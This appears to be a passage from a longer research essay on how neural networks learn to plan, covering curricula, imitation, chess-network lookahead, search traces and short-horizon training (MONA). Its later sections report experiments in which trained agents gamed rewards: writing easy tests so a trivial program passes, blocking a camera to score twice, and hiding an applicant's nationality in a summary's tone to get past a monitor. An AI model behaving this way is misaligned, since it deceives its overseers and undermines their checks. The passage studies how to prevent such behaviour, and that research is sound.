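A curriculum could speed up learning to plan, because easy stages can provide the gradual route that search needs. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes the most relevant experiment. A small language model received a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and had to give the path from the centre to the tip of a particular branch. The graph had ten branches with ten nodes each. The model never found the path, so outcome-based training had nothing to reinforce.

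Three methods intended for such situations also failed. One encourages varied answers. The other two score each step of the model's reasoning by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. If no continuation succeeds, every step scores zero, so these supposedly dense rewards contain no more information than the final one. One of these two methods can estimate the chance of success with a different model, and Prakash and Buvanesh tried this with models that solved about 65% and 85% of the graphs. The steps then received scores that looked useful, but the model in training still failed and often ended up repeating characters or words.

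Adding an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes let the model learn the original task, with no change to the algorithm. Other easy graphs did not work. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often tried two branches and then gave its answer, even on graphs with ten. When they had five branches of only two nodes, the model learned to look up the answer in the list and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. In both cases it solved only the easy half of the mixture, and its average training reward levelled off at about 0.5.

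These failures are also evidence against the simplest version of the delay argument. The full task made up half of the training data throughout, but the model kept a heuristic that worked only on the easy half. Because it got no reward on the hard graphs, trying a third branch or backtracking a little brought no extra reward. Restoring the full task therefore doesn't effectively push a model to search unless the model sometimes succeeds at that task.

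The successful mixture fits the acceleration argument, since the model learned something with easy examples that it did not learn without them. However, the model may not have learned to search. Only one path leads from the tip of a branch back to the centre, so a model could trace that path backwards without comparing branches.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove how much easy examples can matter in a simpler task. The network receives the links of two separate chains of n nodes each, along with a starting node, and has to name the last node of the starting node's chain. It can write down one node after another and earns a reward only if it reaches the correct end. At first it is somewhat more likely to step forward than backward, but it sometimes jumps to a distant node, after which it is equally likely to finish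 at either end. When it starts near the end, a step forward often leads straight to the reward, but when it starts far away it almost always jumps, so the reward contains very little information about whether its earlier steps were good.

The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer. If a share c of the training examples starts within a fixed distance of the end, the network learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε in time at most proportional to n²/(cε²). It can then follow the chain from any starting point, even one farther from the end than any in training. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of n from the end, the network's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. The first result also assumes that there are no examples of intermediate difficulty, but Ran-Milo and colleagues found that training works with them too. The examples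 that start near the end are like the early stages of a backward curriculum, but they come in a fixed mixture instead of on a schedule.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave 52.9% accuracy at that difficulty, while training on a mixture of difficulties 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mixture that stopped at difficulty 10 still gave 91.6% at difficulty 15, although the model had not trained on any problems that hard. Training only on very simple problems did not work either.

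Ran-Milo and colleagues had a language model classify 100 correct solutions to a version of the task with a single chain of dependent variables. In 98 of them, the trained model first traced the chain back from the variable it had to find, then calculated forward. Working out the steps before carrying them out resembles planning, although with only one chain the model had no alternatives to reject.

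Huang and colleagues analyse how far apart a curriculum's levels of difficulty can be. Their transformer can already apply a single operation to a state, and it has to learn which operation to apply at each step of a sequence. It can learn sequences up to some length C from the final answer alone. For sequences longer than about 2C, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small in the sequence length.

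If the training data mix several lengths, each R times the previous one, the network masters them from shortest to longest without any schedule. When R is large, a long plateau precedes each new length, with a duration proportional to d^(C−1), where d is the number of possible states. When R is a moderate constant of at least 2, the plateau is at most proportional to

d^(CR/(C+R) − 1),

apart from logarithmic factors and factors common to both cases. With C = 6 and R = 2, for illustration, the exponent falls from 5 to 0.5. As in the backward curriculum, small steps make an enormous difference.

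The random mixture in *h1* failed badly, although by this reasoning it should have worked, because each length from one to five is at most twice the previous one. Mixtures succeeded in the experiments by Prakash and Buvanesh and by Ran-Milo and colleagues. The tasks and training settings differ too much to tell whether some tasks require strict ordering or whether the *h1* run was unstable.

Both theories explain how a network learns to carry out many steps in the right order, but neither the chains nor the sequences of operations require it to compare alternatives. To search, a network must work out where a series of pushes leads, which takes a long sequence of correct steps, and then use the results to choose between moves. A curriculum is more likely to teach this if policies that don't compare their options already do badly on its easy examples. Such policies evidently did too well on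 the two-branch graphs.

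## Demonstrations: copying the results of planning

A curriculum still leaves the learner to discover which actions work, whereas a demonstration simply provides them. In imitation learning, the training data are pairs of a situation s and the action a* that an expert took there. Training adjusts the policy π to reduce the loss

−log π(a* | s),

added up over all the pairs. The loss is 0 when the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls. If the expert's third move in the 20-move puzzle avoids a trap, the learner gets the right answer for move 3 directly, whatever happens on move 20. Every action has its own target, so there is no long-range credit to assign.

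This helps the learner more than even a reward shaped with V*, which rates an action only after the learner has tried it. But the expert may have chosen the move by comparing several sequences of pushes, and a record of actions leaves that comparison out. As with a shaped reward, the learner could produce the right moves with either rules or search. A demonstration can also include the search as part of the behaviour to copy, by recording the moves the expert considered, where each one led and which ones the expert rejected.

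### A lookahead task that imitation fails to teach

Demonstrations of actions alone can fail to teach even very simple lookahead. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used path-star graphs, the star-shaped puzzles that Prakash and Buvanesh later tried to train models to solve with outcome rewards. The model is given the links in shuffled order and has to write out the path from the centre to the tip of one of d equally long branches. Only the first step involves a choice, because each node after that has at most one link leading outward.

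Language models usually learn from demonstrations by teacher-forcing. The model predicts each item of the answer from the correct earlier items, even if it would have written something else. Suppose the correct path is 12, 5, 31, 8. To predict 31, the model is given the previous node, 5, and only has to find the link that leads out of it, without working out where the path is going. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat doesn't help with the first step, because the centre has d outgoing links and the right one depends on which branch ends at 8.

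The cheat also removes most of the training signal. Once the model can look up the later steps, their loss is close to 0 and it learns almost nothing more from them. It must still learn the first step, which requires tracing the branch back from its tip through several lookups in a row. If any lookup is wrong, the answer is usually wrong too. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, there are 100,000 combinations to try, but only 50 candidates if the model can learn each lookup separately. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning from the first step alone takes time exponential in the number of lookups, assuming that partly correct combinations provide no useful signal.

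Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a network with a different design, on up to 200,000 examples. The models fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right branch only about 1/d of the time (50% for two branches, 20% for five). When given a random first step, they almost always followed that branch to its end, as expected if they had learned the cheat.

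Two changes to training helped. The first was to write the path backwards, from the tip to the centre. This makes every step a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch could then learn the task. The second was to hide the correct earlier steps, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This was usually too hard, but on some of the easier graphs the model learned every step, including the first. In one such case, it learned the nodes nearest the tip before the others, which suggests that it worked backwards without being told to.

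### Disputes over the cause

Later work has reproduced the failure several times. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found it on four sizes of graph, and *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports about 20% accuracy with five branches. Researchers disagree about why it happens. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained small models from scratch 11 times on each of several versions of the task. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model learned the task.

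| Version of the task | 2 branches | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predict only the first step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the path backwards | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| List each branch's links in order | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| The same, with the question before the graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The second row shows that the cheat does not directly block learning. The model has no later steps to predict, so it cannot use the cheat, but it still fails because the first step alone teaches it too little. The last two rows show that the way the graph is written also matters.

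In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), the models received newly generated graphs throughout training, which reduced the scope for memorising examples. They still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes. Several small changes made the task learnable: hiding some of the earlier steps, asking for a path to any node on a branch rather than always to its tip, mixing branches of different lengths, or training on certain trees and testing on path-star graphs. Frydenlund argues that each change adds examples that require only part of the backward trace. These examples serve the same purpose as the easy examples in a curriculum. None of the changes worked reliably as the graphs grew.

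Frydenlund also argues that the hard part of the task is joining links into a path, not planning. In one test, the model first had to list the start of each branch together with its tip. It could list the starts in the right order but usually failed to match them with their tips, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. This weakens the case that imitation discourages planning in particular. A model that can't follow a chain of links can't search either, but its failure doesn't show that it would still fail to compare options if it could follow the chain.

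Models trained with other objectives can also solve the task. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* reports near-perfect accuracy from models that fill in hidden parts of the answer in varying orders, although their training was unstable. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) also reports success from training models to predict hidden tokens. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token solved close to 100% of the graphs. Models can therefore learn lookahead from correct answers, but whether they do depends heavily on what they can see during training.

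Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how much lookahead models can discover when the training examples all have the same length and the only target is the first step. A small transformer trained from scratch succeeded when branches had three nodes beyond the centre but failed at four. Bachmann and Nagarajan had measured first-step accuracy on graphs with four nodes per branch, just past this limit. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples and its written reasoning turned off. These limits are generous because a model only had to beat chance detectably for at least one of the branch counts tested.

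Language models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps stayed at chance, yet models trained on five-step problems could solve some with eight. So the network had the capacity for the longer computation, but training directly on examples of that length failed to discover it.

### Chess networks that copied the results of search

Demonstrations can also produce lookahead. In the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, a tree search uses a neural network to decide which moves to explore. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network learned by supervised training on the results of searches guided by an earlier version. The training target is the share of the search spent on each move, so it contains some information about the alternatives as well as the best move.

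Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. The best line of play in each puzzle consists of the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they call the third move. They made a small change to each position that affected the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. Then they ran the strong network on the original position and replaced its internal activity for one square with the activity from the altered position.

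Replacing the activity on the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. At one layer, it reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised network.

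They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million similar numbers, and setting it alone to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. The network evidently uses information about the later move to choose the earlier one.

This is good evidence that giving a network the correct answer at every step doesn't make lookahead unnecessary. Leela's network never had to work out which early move led to a distant win, but it learned to look ahead anyway, presumably because this helped it predict which moves the search would choose. However, the puzzles were chosen to be hard to solve with simple rules, so lookahead may matter much less in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and did not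 test whether the network compares several.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this on a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They traced which internal features affected the probability of each candidate move, and found largely separate, parallel pathways for different moves. In one position, the features included some that represented the squares an opposing rook defends. The network therefore assesses several moves at once, which is part of what search requires. But its final stage calculates a score for each move separately, so parallel pathways could also appear in a network that scored each move by rules. In the same position, the network gave a move that delivered checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture.

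Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many errors of this sort in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move appeared at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The signs of lookahead were still there, but the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87.3% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice. Altering the network's activity to counteract this preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

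The search results that the network was trained to copy would have put almost all the weight on the correct move in these puzzles, so the training target did not cause the mistakes. Training had produced both lookahead and general rules about safe play, and in rare positions the network followed the rules instead of the lookahead. A network can therefore contain lookahead and still act on heuristics that contradict it.

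### Strong chess without a separate search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search program's skill a network can learn. They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict the estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

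The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, and a rating of 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish used to train it. Almost every game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before, so memorised positions can't explain these results.

The main network learned from more than demonstrations, because it was trained on Stockfish's ratings of bad moves as well as good ones. In a comparison of smaller networks, one that predicted a value for each move solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles, while one that learned only Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the larger number of training examples that the values provide.

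These tests measured how well the network plays, not how it chooses its moves, so they don't show that a good enough set of heuristics can replace search in chess. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may also look ahead internally. With the total number of parameters held fixed, deeper networks did better up to about 16 layers. This would make sense if they worked out consequences in stages, but extra layers can also improve heuristics.

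Copying the value of each move did not give the network all of its teacher's ability to plan. In a winning position, the network might rate a checkmate in three moves and another in five as equally certain to win. Because it has no memory of its previous move, it can switch between these plans and fail to finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had to consult Stockfish when the top five moves all looked winning.

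### Copying the search itself

Written search traces make planning an explicit part of the demonstration. Xu and colleagues let models write out the backward trace before giving their answer on a path-star graph. Within 20 training updates, the models learned to solve graphs that required 20 steps of lookahead, the most tested. Without the written steps, no model had discovered a method for graphs that required more than five. Demonstrating the method as well as the answer can therefore help a lot, although the method here follows only one path.

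Two systems from 2024 learned from searches that considered real alternatives. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained Searchformer, a transformer, to predict the steps the A* search algorithm takes when solving mazes and Sokoban puzzles. The training traces recorded which positions A* added to its list of candidates and which it examined next. Further training on shorter successful traces reduced the amount of search. The final model solved 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles with an optimal plan and used up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program it had originally copied.

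In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues trained a language model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The training text recorded the attempts of simple search programs, including dead ends, backtracking and some attempts that never reached a solution. The model's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on correct solutions. The correct solutions were less useful as demonstrations because they did not show what to do after a wrong turn.

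Models of this kind search in the text they write. They don't have to search inside the network, which may only apply a learned rule to choose each next line of the trace. The whole system still compares possible futures before it commits to an answer, so it counts as decision-time planning. However, Frydenlund reports that Saparov and colleagues had a model write out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backs up, and the model still had problems with larger graphs.

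### Predicting people who plan

Most demonstrations that language models learn from are ordinary human writing, which seldom includes the planning behind it. One argument holds that predicting such text well requires modelling the planning anyway. If a chess player chose a move because it forces checkmate five moves later, a predictor that can find the checkmate should assign the move a higher probability than one that can't. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a novelist who decides on a character's backstory, then writes an opening conflict that the backstory will later resolve. A model may need some idea of that resolution to predict the opening well.

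The argument shows that planning can reduce the loss, but not by how much. On a path-star graph with five branches, a model that guesses the first step has an average loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, on that step. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains one such choice, and the loss on each of the other tokens is 3 bits, in line with Ord's estimate for most of pretraining. Learning to plan would then reduce the total loss by less than 0.1%. Gradient descent would first find many easier improvements in vocabulary, grammar and facts.

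A predictor also doesn't always need to plan as the writer did. People often make the same plans in similar situations, so a model can learn what they usually do. Text also contains explanations, worked solutions and accounts of abandoned attempts, which are partial search traces. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that teacher-forcing would lead a model to write arbitrary conflicts into a story and then contrive endings for them. Frydenlund doubts that the path-star failure will be as severe on complex tasks, because small changes make the path-star task learnable. Predictors therefore have an incentive to model planning, but its strength depends on how often planning affects the text and how much of the text simpler patterns can predict.

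### How copying errors grow with the length of the task

Imitation also has a problem of its own with long tasks. The demonstrations cover situations that the expert reached, and a single mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went. Ross and Bagnell analysed this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the learner has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and after a mistake it loses a reward of 1 on every remaining step. A mistake at step t of a task with T steps costs T − t + 1, so the expected loss is at most

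ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2.

For ε = 0.01, this is 2.1 when T is 20 and 8.2 when T is 40, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the loss. If the learner could return to the expert's path immediately after each mistake, the loss would be at most εT, or 0.2 and 0.4 for the same two lengths. A later method, DAgger, has the expert label the situations the learner itself reaches, which makes the loss grow close to linearly with T when mistakes are recoverable.

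Foster, Block and Misra revised this picture in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They measure the learner's error over whole episodes instead of single steps. Suppose an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation provides n demonstrations, and the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's. By minimising the loss −log π(a* | s), the learner gets a policy whose probability of ever departing from the expert's actions in an episode is at most roughly log|Π|/n. If an episode's total reward is between 0 and R, the expected loss is at most on the order of

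R log|Π| / n.

The bound does not include the number of steps. In the 20-move puzzle, R is 1 however long the solution is. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T. This is compatible with the older result because a longer demonstration also contains more examples, which can reduce ε. However, the set of policies must not grow with T. A network that uses the same parameters at every step can meet this condition, but a learner with a separate rule for each step generally can't.

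A long horizon therefore doesn't by itself make imitation fail, just as it doesn't make planning necessary. The more important factor is how large a set of policies must be to include one that matches the expert. If the expert searched, simple rules may not match its choices in new positions, and the guarantee would not apply to those rules. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the policy with the lowest loss. In the path-star experiments, a suitable policy existed, but gradient descent did not find it.

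### When reward follows imitation

Developers often use demonstrations to get reinforcement learning started. If imitation makes each move in the 20-move puzzle correct with probability 0.9, the policy solves the puzzle in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of attempts. That is about one in eight instead of one in 1.1 trillion, so reinforcement learning can immediately use the final reward to distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

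Switching from imitation to a final reward also changes the pressure toward search. Imitation penalises any departure from the expert's move, even an improvement. Training on a final reward removes that penalty, so it can favour search on puzzles that search would solve and the expert's habits would not.

Two game systems used this sequence. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games of StarCraft, which put it above about 84% of ranked players, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019. Reinforcement learning against other versions of itself raised this to 99.8%. OpenAI's Minecraft system began by imitating about 70,000 hours of online video. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues report that reinforcement learning from this starting point produced a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes, while the same training from a randomly initialized network earned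 almost no reward. Both results show that imitation made exploration much easier, but not whether the later gains came from search or from better heuristics.

Both systems also included a penalty for moving too far from the imitation policy, to keep further training from erasing what had been learned by imitation. Such a penalty can keep a policy using copied heuristics even when another method works better. In one common form, the best achievable policy multiplies each option's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the option's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a policy writes out a search in 1% of attempts and gets a reward of 1, while its usual heuristic gets 0. The best achievable policy then searches in 99.6% of attempts if β = 0.1, but in only 7% if β = 0.5.

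Demonstrations that include some searching therefore give a model search behavior that the final reward can strengthen. Gandhi and colleagues continued training their Countdown model using feedback on whether its answers were correct. It then solved 36% of the problems it had previously failed, including some that none of the search programs it had learned from could solve.

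## Task decomposition and step-by-step judging: who does the planning

A developer who can't demonstrate a long task from start to finish may still be able to divide it into pieces small enough to check. Suppose an AI system has to write an appointment-booking program for a clinic in 100 steps, where a step might be writing a function or running a test. The developer splits the project into ten parts of ten steps each. Part 1 is the database, and part 9 is the screen where patients manage their appointments.

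Splitting the project up would make it far easier to learn if the parts didn't affect one another. With four options at each of 100 steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, ways to carry out the whole project. A learner that can solve each of the ten 10-step parts separately has only 10 × 4¹⁰, or about 10.5 million, possibilities to try.

Splitting a task into parts makes some choices local, such as how to write a function that only one part uses. Other choices still affect the whole task, including the order of the parts, the interfaces through which they exchange data, and what to sacrifice when time is short. If each of ten parts has three possible interfaces, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and somebody has to choose one that works.

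The choice of database layout can look local to part 1 even though it affects later parts. A quick layout that stores only single appointments takes 4 steps, while a general one that also handles repeat appointments takes 10. Both pass every test for part 1. But if the clinic wants repeat appointments in part 9, rebuilding the quick layout will take another 20 steps.

### Who divides the work

A human can define the parts in advance, specify the interfaces and test each part separately. The reward for the policy that builds the database then doesn't depend on what happens in part 9, so the policy doesn't need to look more than ten steps ahead. The human has to foresee the repeat appointments and ask for the general layout. If the human doesn't foresee them, the policy will learn to build the quick layout, and more training on part 1 won't correct this.

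Alternatively, a second model can assign the parts to a worker model, which still needs only local foresight. The assigning model makes about ten decisions instead of 100, which makes credit assignment easier. But if its reward depends on the finished program, its first decision can still affect a reward that arrives 90 steps later, so it is under as much pressure to anticipate the rebuild as a single model working on the whole project would be.

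*Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (Pastukhov, 2025) describes a system of this kind, called HalfWeg. Given a starting position and a target position, one network proposes a landmark, which is a position to reach on the way. The level below splits each half of the journey again, and after five levels another network chooses the moves. During training, a search program tried 100 random landmarks at a time, simulated the results and kept the plan that ended closest to the target. The networks then learned to reproduce the best plans.

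The system solved 13% of new puzzles when it called the top level once, with plans that averaged 65 steps. It solved 46% when it tried every possible final position for the player, and over 90% when it also searched over landmarks, which took 36,000 calls per puzzle. The top level can't choose landmarks by looking only at the next few moves, because a landmark is useless if the puzzle is unsolvable from there. We can't tell from the success rates whether the network compares landmarks internally or recognises good ones by rule, but the large gain from search suggests that it learned an incomplete substitute for planning.

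The developer can also let one model work on the whole project while a judge scores each step. Nobody has to divide the work in advance, and the model can propose its own order and interfaces. Whether it has to look ahead to part 9 depends on what the judge considers and whether later scores also count toward earlier steps.

### Judging the process or the outcome

In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argue for judging steps. Outcome supervision adjusts every component of a system according to the final result. Process supervision divides the task into steps people can understand and gives feedback directly on them. The paper compares process supervision to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes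 succeed.

Task decomposition and step-by-step judging are meant to reduce long tasks to short ones that make sense on their own. The designer can divide the task, or the system can do so as it works, since dividing a task is itself a subtask. Ought argues that process supervision can help with tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades. Process supervision also gives a system less opportunity to earn reward by gaming the measure of success.

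Experiments on mathematics problems give some support to process supervision. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues found that feedback on each step and feedback on the final answer led to similar rates of wrong answers, but that correct reasoning required either feedback on steps or a learned judge that imitated it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used learned judges to choose among many attempted solutions to harder problems. A judge trained on human ratings of individual steps chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a judge trained on final answers.

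Human ratings are expensive, so developers also generate scores automatically. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) has a model finish the solution several times from a given step, and scores the step by whether those attempts reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning with these scores raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics questions from 77.9% to 84.1%. Each step gets its own score, but that score depends on outcomes. A step-level reward is therefore not necessarily process supervision in Ought's sense and can favour foresight as much as a final reward does.

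Even a judge who looks only at the current step may not shorten the policy's planning horizon. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the rewards that follow it. The policy can therefore learn to choose a database layout in part 1 that earns its work in part 9 a higher score, even if the judge of part 1 never considers part 9.

### Training each step on a forecast

MONA, the short-horizon training method introduced earlier, prevents credit from passing backwards between steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the ordinary rule, which in state s favours the action a that maximizes

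r(s, a) + E[v(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and v(s′) is the expected sum of later rewards, with any discounting included. MONA instead favours the action that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may think as far ahead as they like but must not base the forecast on what actually happens after the action. The rule resembles the shortest-horizon version of Cheng and colleagues' heuristic-guided method, but Farquhar and colleagues use it to control which strategies a system learns rather than to speed up learning.

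Suppose training treats each part of the clinic project as one long step, and every unit of work costs 1. If the clinic does turn out to want repeat appointments, the two layouts receive these rewards:

| What counts toward the reward for the layout | Quick layout | General layout |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the database only | −4 | −10 |
| All later work that depends on it | −24 | −10 |
| Work on the database and the forecast of a judge who is sure of the rebuild | −24 | −10 |
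| The same, with a judge who gives the rebuild a 10% chance | −6 | −10 |

Under MONA, the general layout earns the higher reward only if the judge thinks the rebuild is more than 30% likely. If the judge underestimates that chance, training won't correct the mistake unless the judge's forecasts improve, because the work in part 9 doesn't lower the reward for the quick layout.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their model of the incentives, a system trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. Training therefore gives it no reason to set up a multi-step reward hack, though it still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the judge.

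### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In two, they used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with only two steps. In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a short program and then wrote the program. A separate model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage, and the program's reward depended on how many tests it passed. If the program has to recognise isosceles triangles, for instance, the model can write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, and a program that always answers "true" will pass.

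Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests of this kind. That model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both models received the same scores for the same behaviour, but with MONA, the reward for the program didn't reinforce the choice of tests.

The second task was to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model conveyed the nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions got much worse when Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on the application. The MONA model didn't get worse with this change,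 and it scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

The loan task is a poor test of how well a judge's approval can guide a policy. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. Ordinary training still produced hidden signals instead of open mentions. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

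The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn the reward twice. In the original neural-network runs, as reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), the agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

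Those MONA agents received exact forecasts, calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced the forecasts with a learned judge made of two classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting exploitation. The best run had no exploitation but only 11.9% intended behaviour. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may not have learned enough to do either. The result leaves open whether a learned judge would prevent exploitation by a competent agent.

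Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons between one step and the whole task, using a version of Camera Dropbox that calculates the best action for every position without a neural network. With noisier forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but too long a horizon brought back the exploit. A longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. In a small example they constructed, looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91, because the route that looks best over two steps leads to a large loss on the third.

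The experiments are good evidence that MONA can stop training from reinforcing certain multi-step strategies. But they only measured the systems' behavior, so they don't provide direct evidence about whether the systems learned to choose actions by search.

### Planning to predict approval

Short-horizon training can probably still favour planning. If the judge's forecasts are ideal, rᴵ + rᴬ equals Q*(s, a), the action's true long-term value. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA then produces an optimal policy for the original task. As with shaping by V*, the policy may still have to look ahead to recognise the right action in an unfamiliar project.

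This seems to have happened in the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied, which learned to look ahead by training on a separate target for each position. A search program produced those targets, so it closely resembles a judge with foresight.

Under MONA, the pressure to plan also depends on how far ahead the judge looks, rather than directly on the task's length. If the judge considers only the next two parts of the clinic project, the quick layout gets −4 and the general one gets −10. A policy that predicts the rebuild in part 9 loses reward if it acts on that prediction. Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that the system has no reason to learn strategies the overseer can't understand, because those strategies earn no extra approval.

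The policy may not need to plan as far ahead as the judge does. If the judge always approves general layouts for programs with a calendar, the policy can learn that rule. A simple rule will predict the judge's opinion less well in projects where it depends on an unusual combination of requirements. Hubinger and colleagues add that a system that learns to model people's planning could reuse the same mechanism for its own decisions.

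A single step can also contain a lot of planning. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes considers a system that thinks for five hours, unobserved and cut off from the outside world, before it proposes sending an email. A judge who scores only the email still rewards whatever reasoning leads to proposals the judge likes. Developers can limit this with smaller steps, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. But the judge has to forecast more consequences when the step is smaller.

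Byrnes expects these forecasts to become very laborious. Suppose the system finds a fault in a software library in step 12 of the clinic project, and in step 73 has to decide whether to use that library. A judge who looks only at step 73 may prefer the library because it seems convenient. To recognise the better choice, the judge has to know what happened earlier, and in a complicated project this could take almost as much work as redoing the project. Byrnes therefore doubts that the method can produce very capable systems with a reasonable amount of work, unless the systems do so much thinking within each step that the old concerns about planning return.

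Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can reduce performance. They doubt that it would have led DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo to play Move 37, which expert players at first took for a mistake. But they prove that if the forecasts accurately value each action, assuming an expert completes the task, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Choosing the best next action according to those values can improve on the expert's choice. The judge also doesn't need to be able to carry out the project, since evaluating a plan is often easier than producing one.

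### When the judge sees the outcome

Developers could make forecasting easier by letting the judge see what happens next. Another model could finish the clinic program, and the judge could approve the database layout if the program works. Each update would still concern one step, but approval would depend on all the later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of a model make the final decision and basing approval of the summary on the result. The model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen model responded to that tone. Training on one step no longer prevented a strategy that depended on the next.

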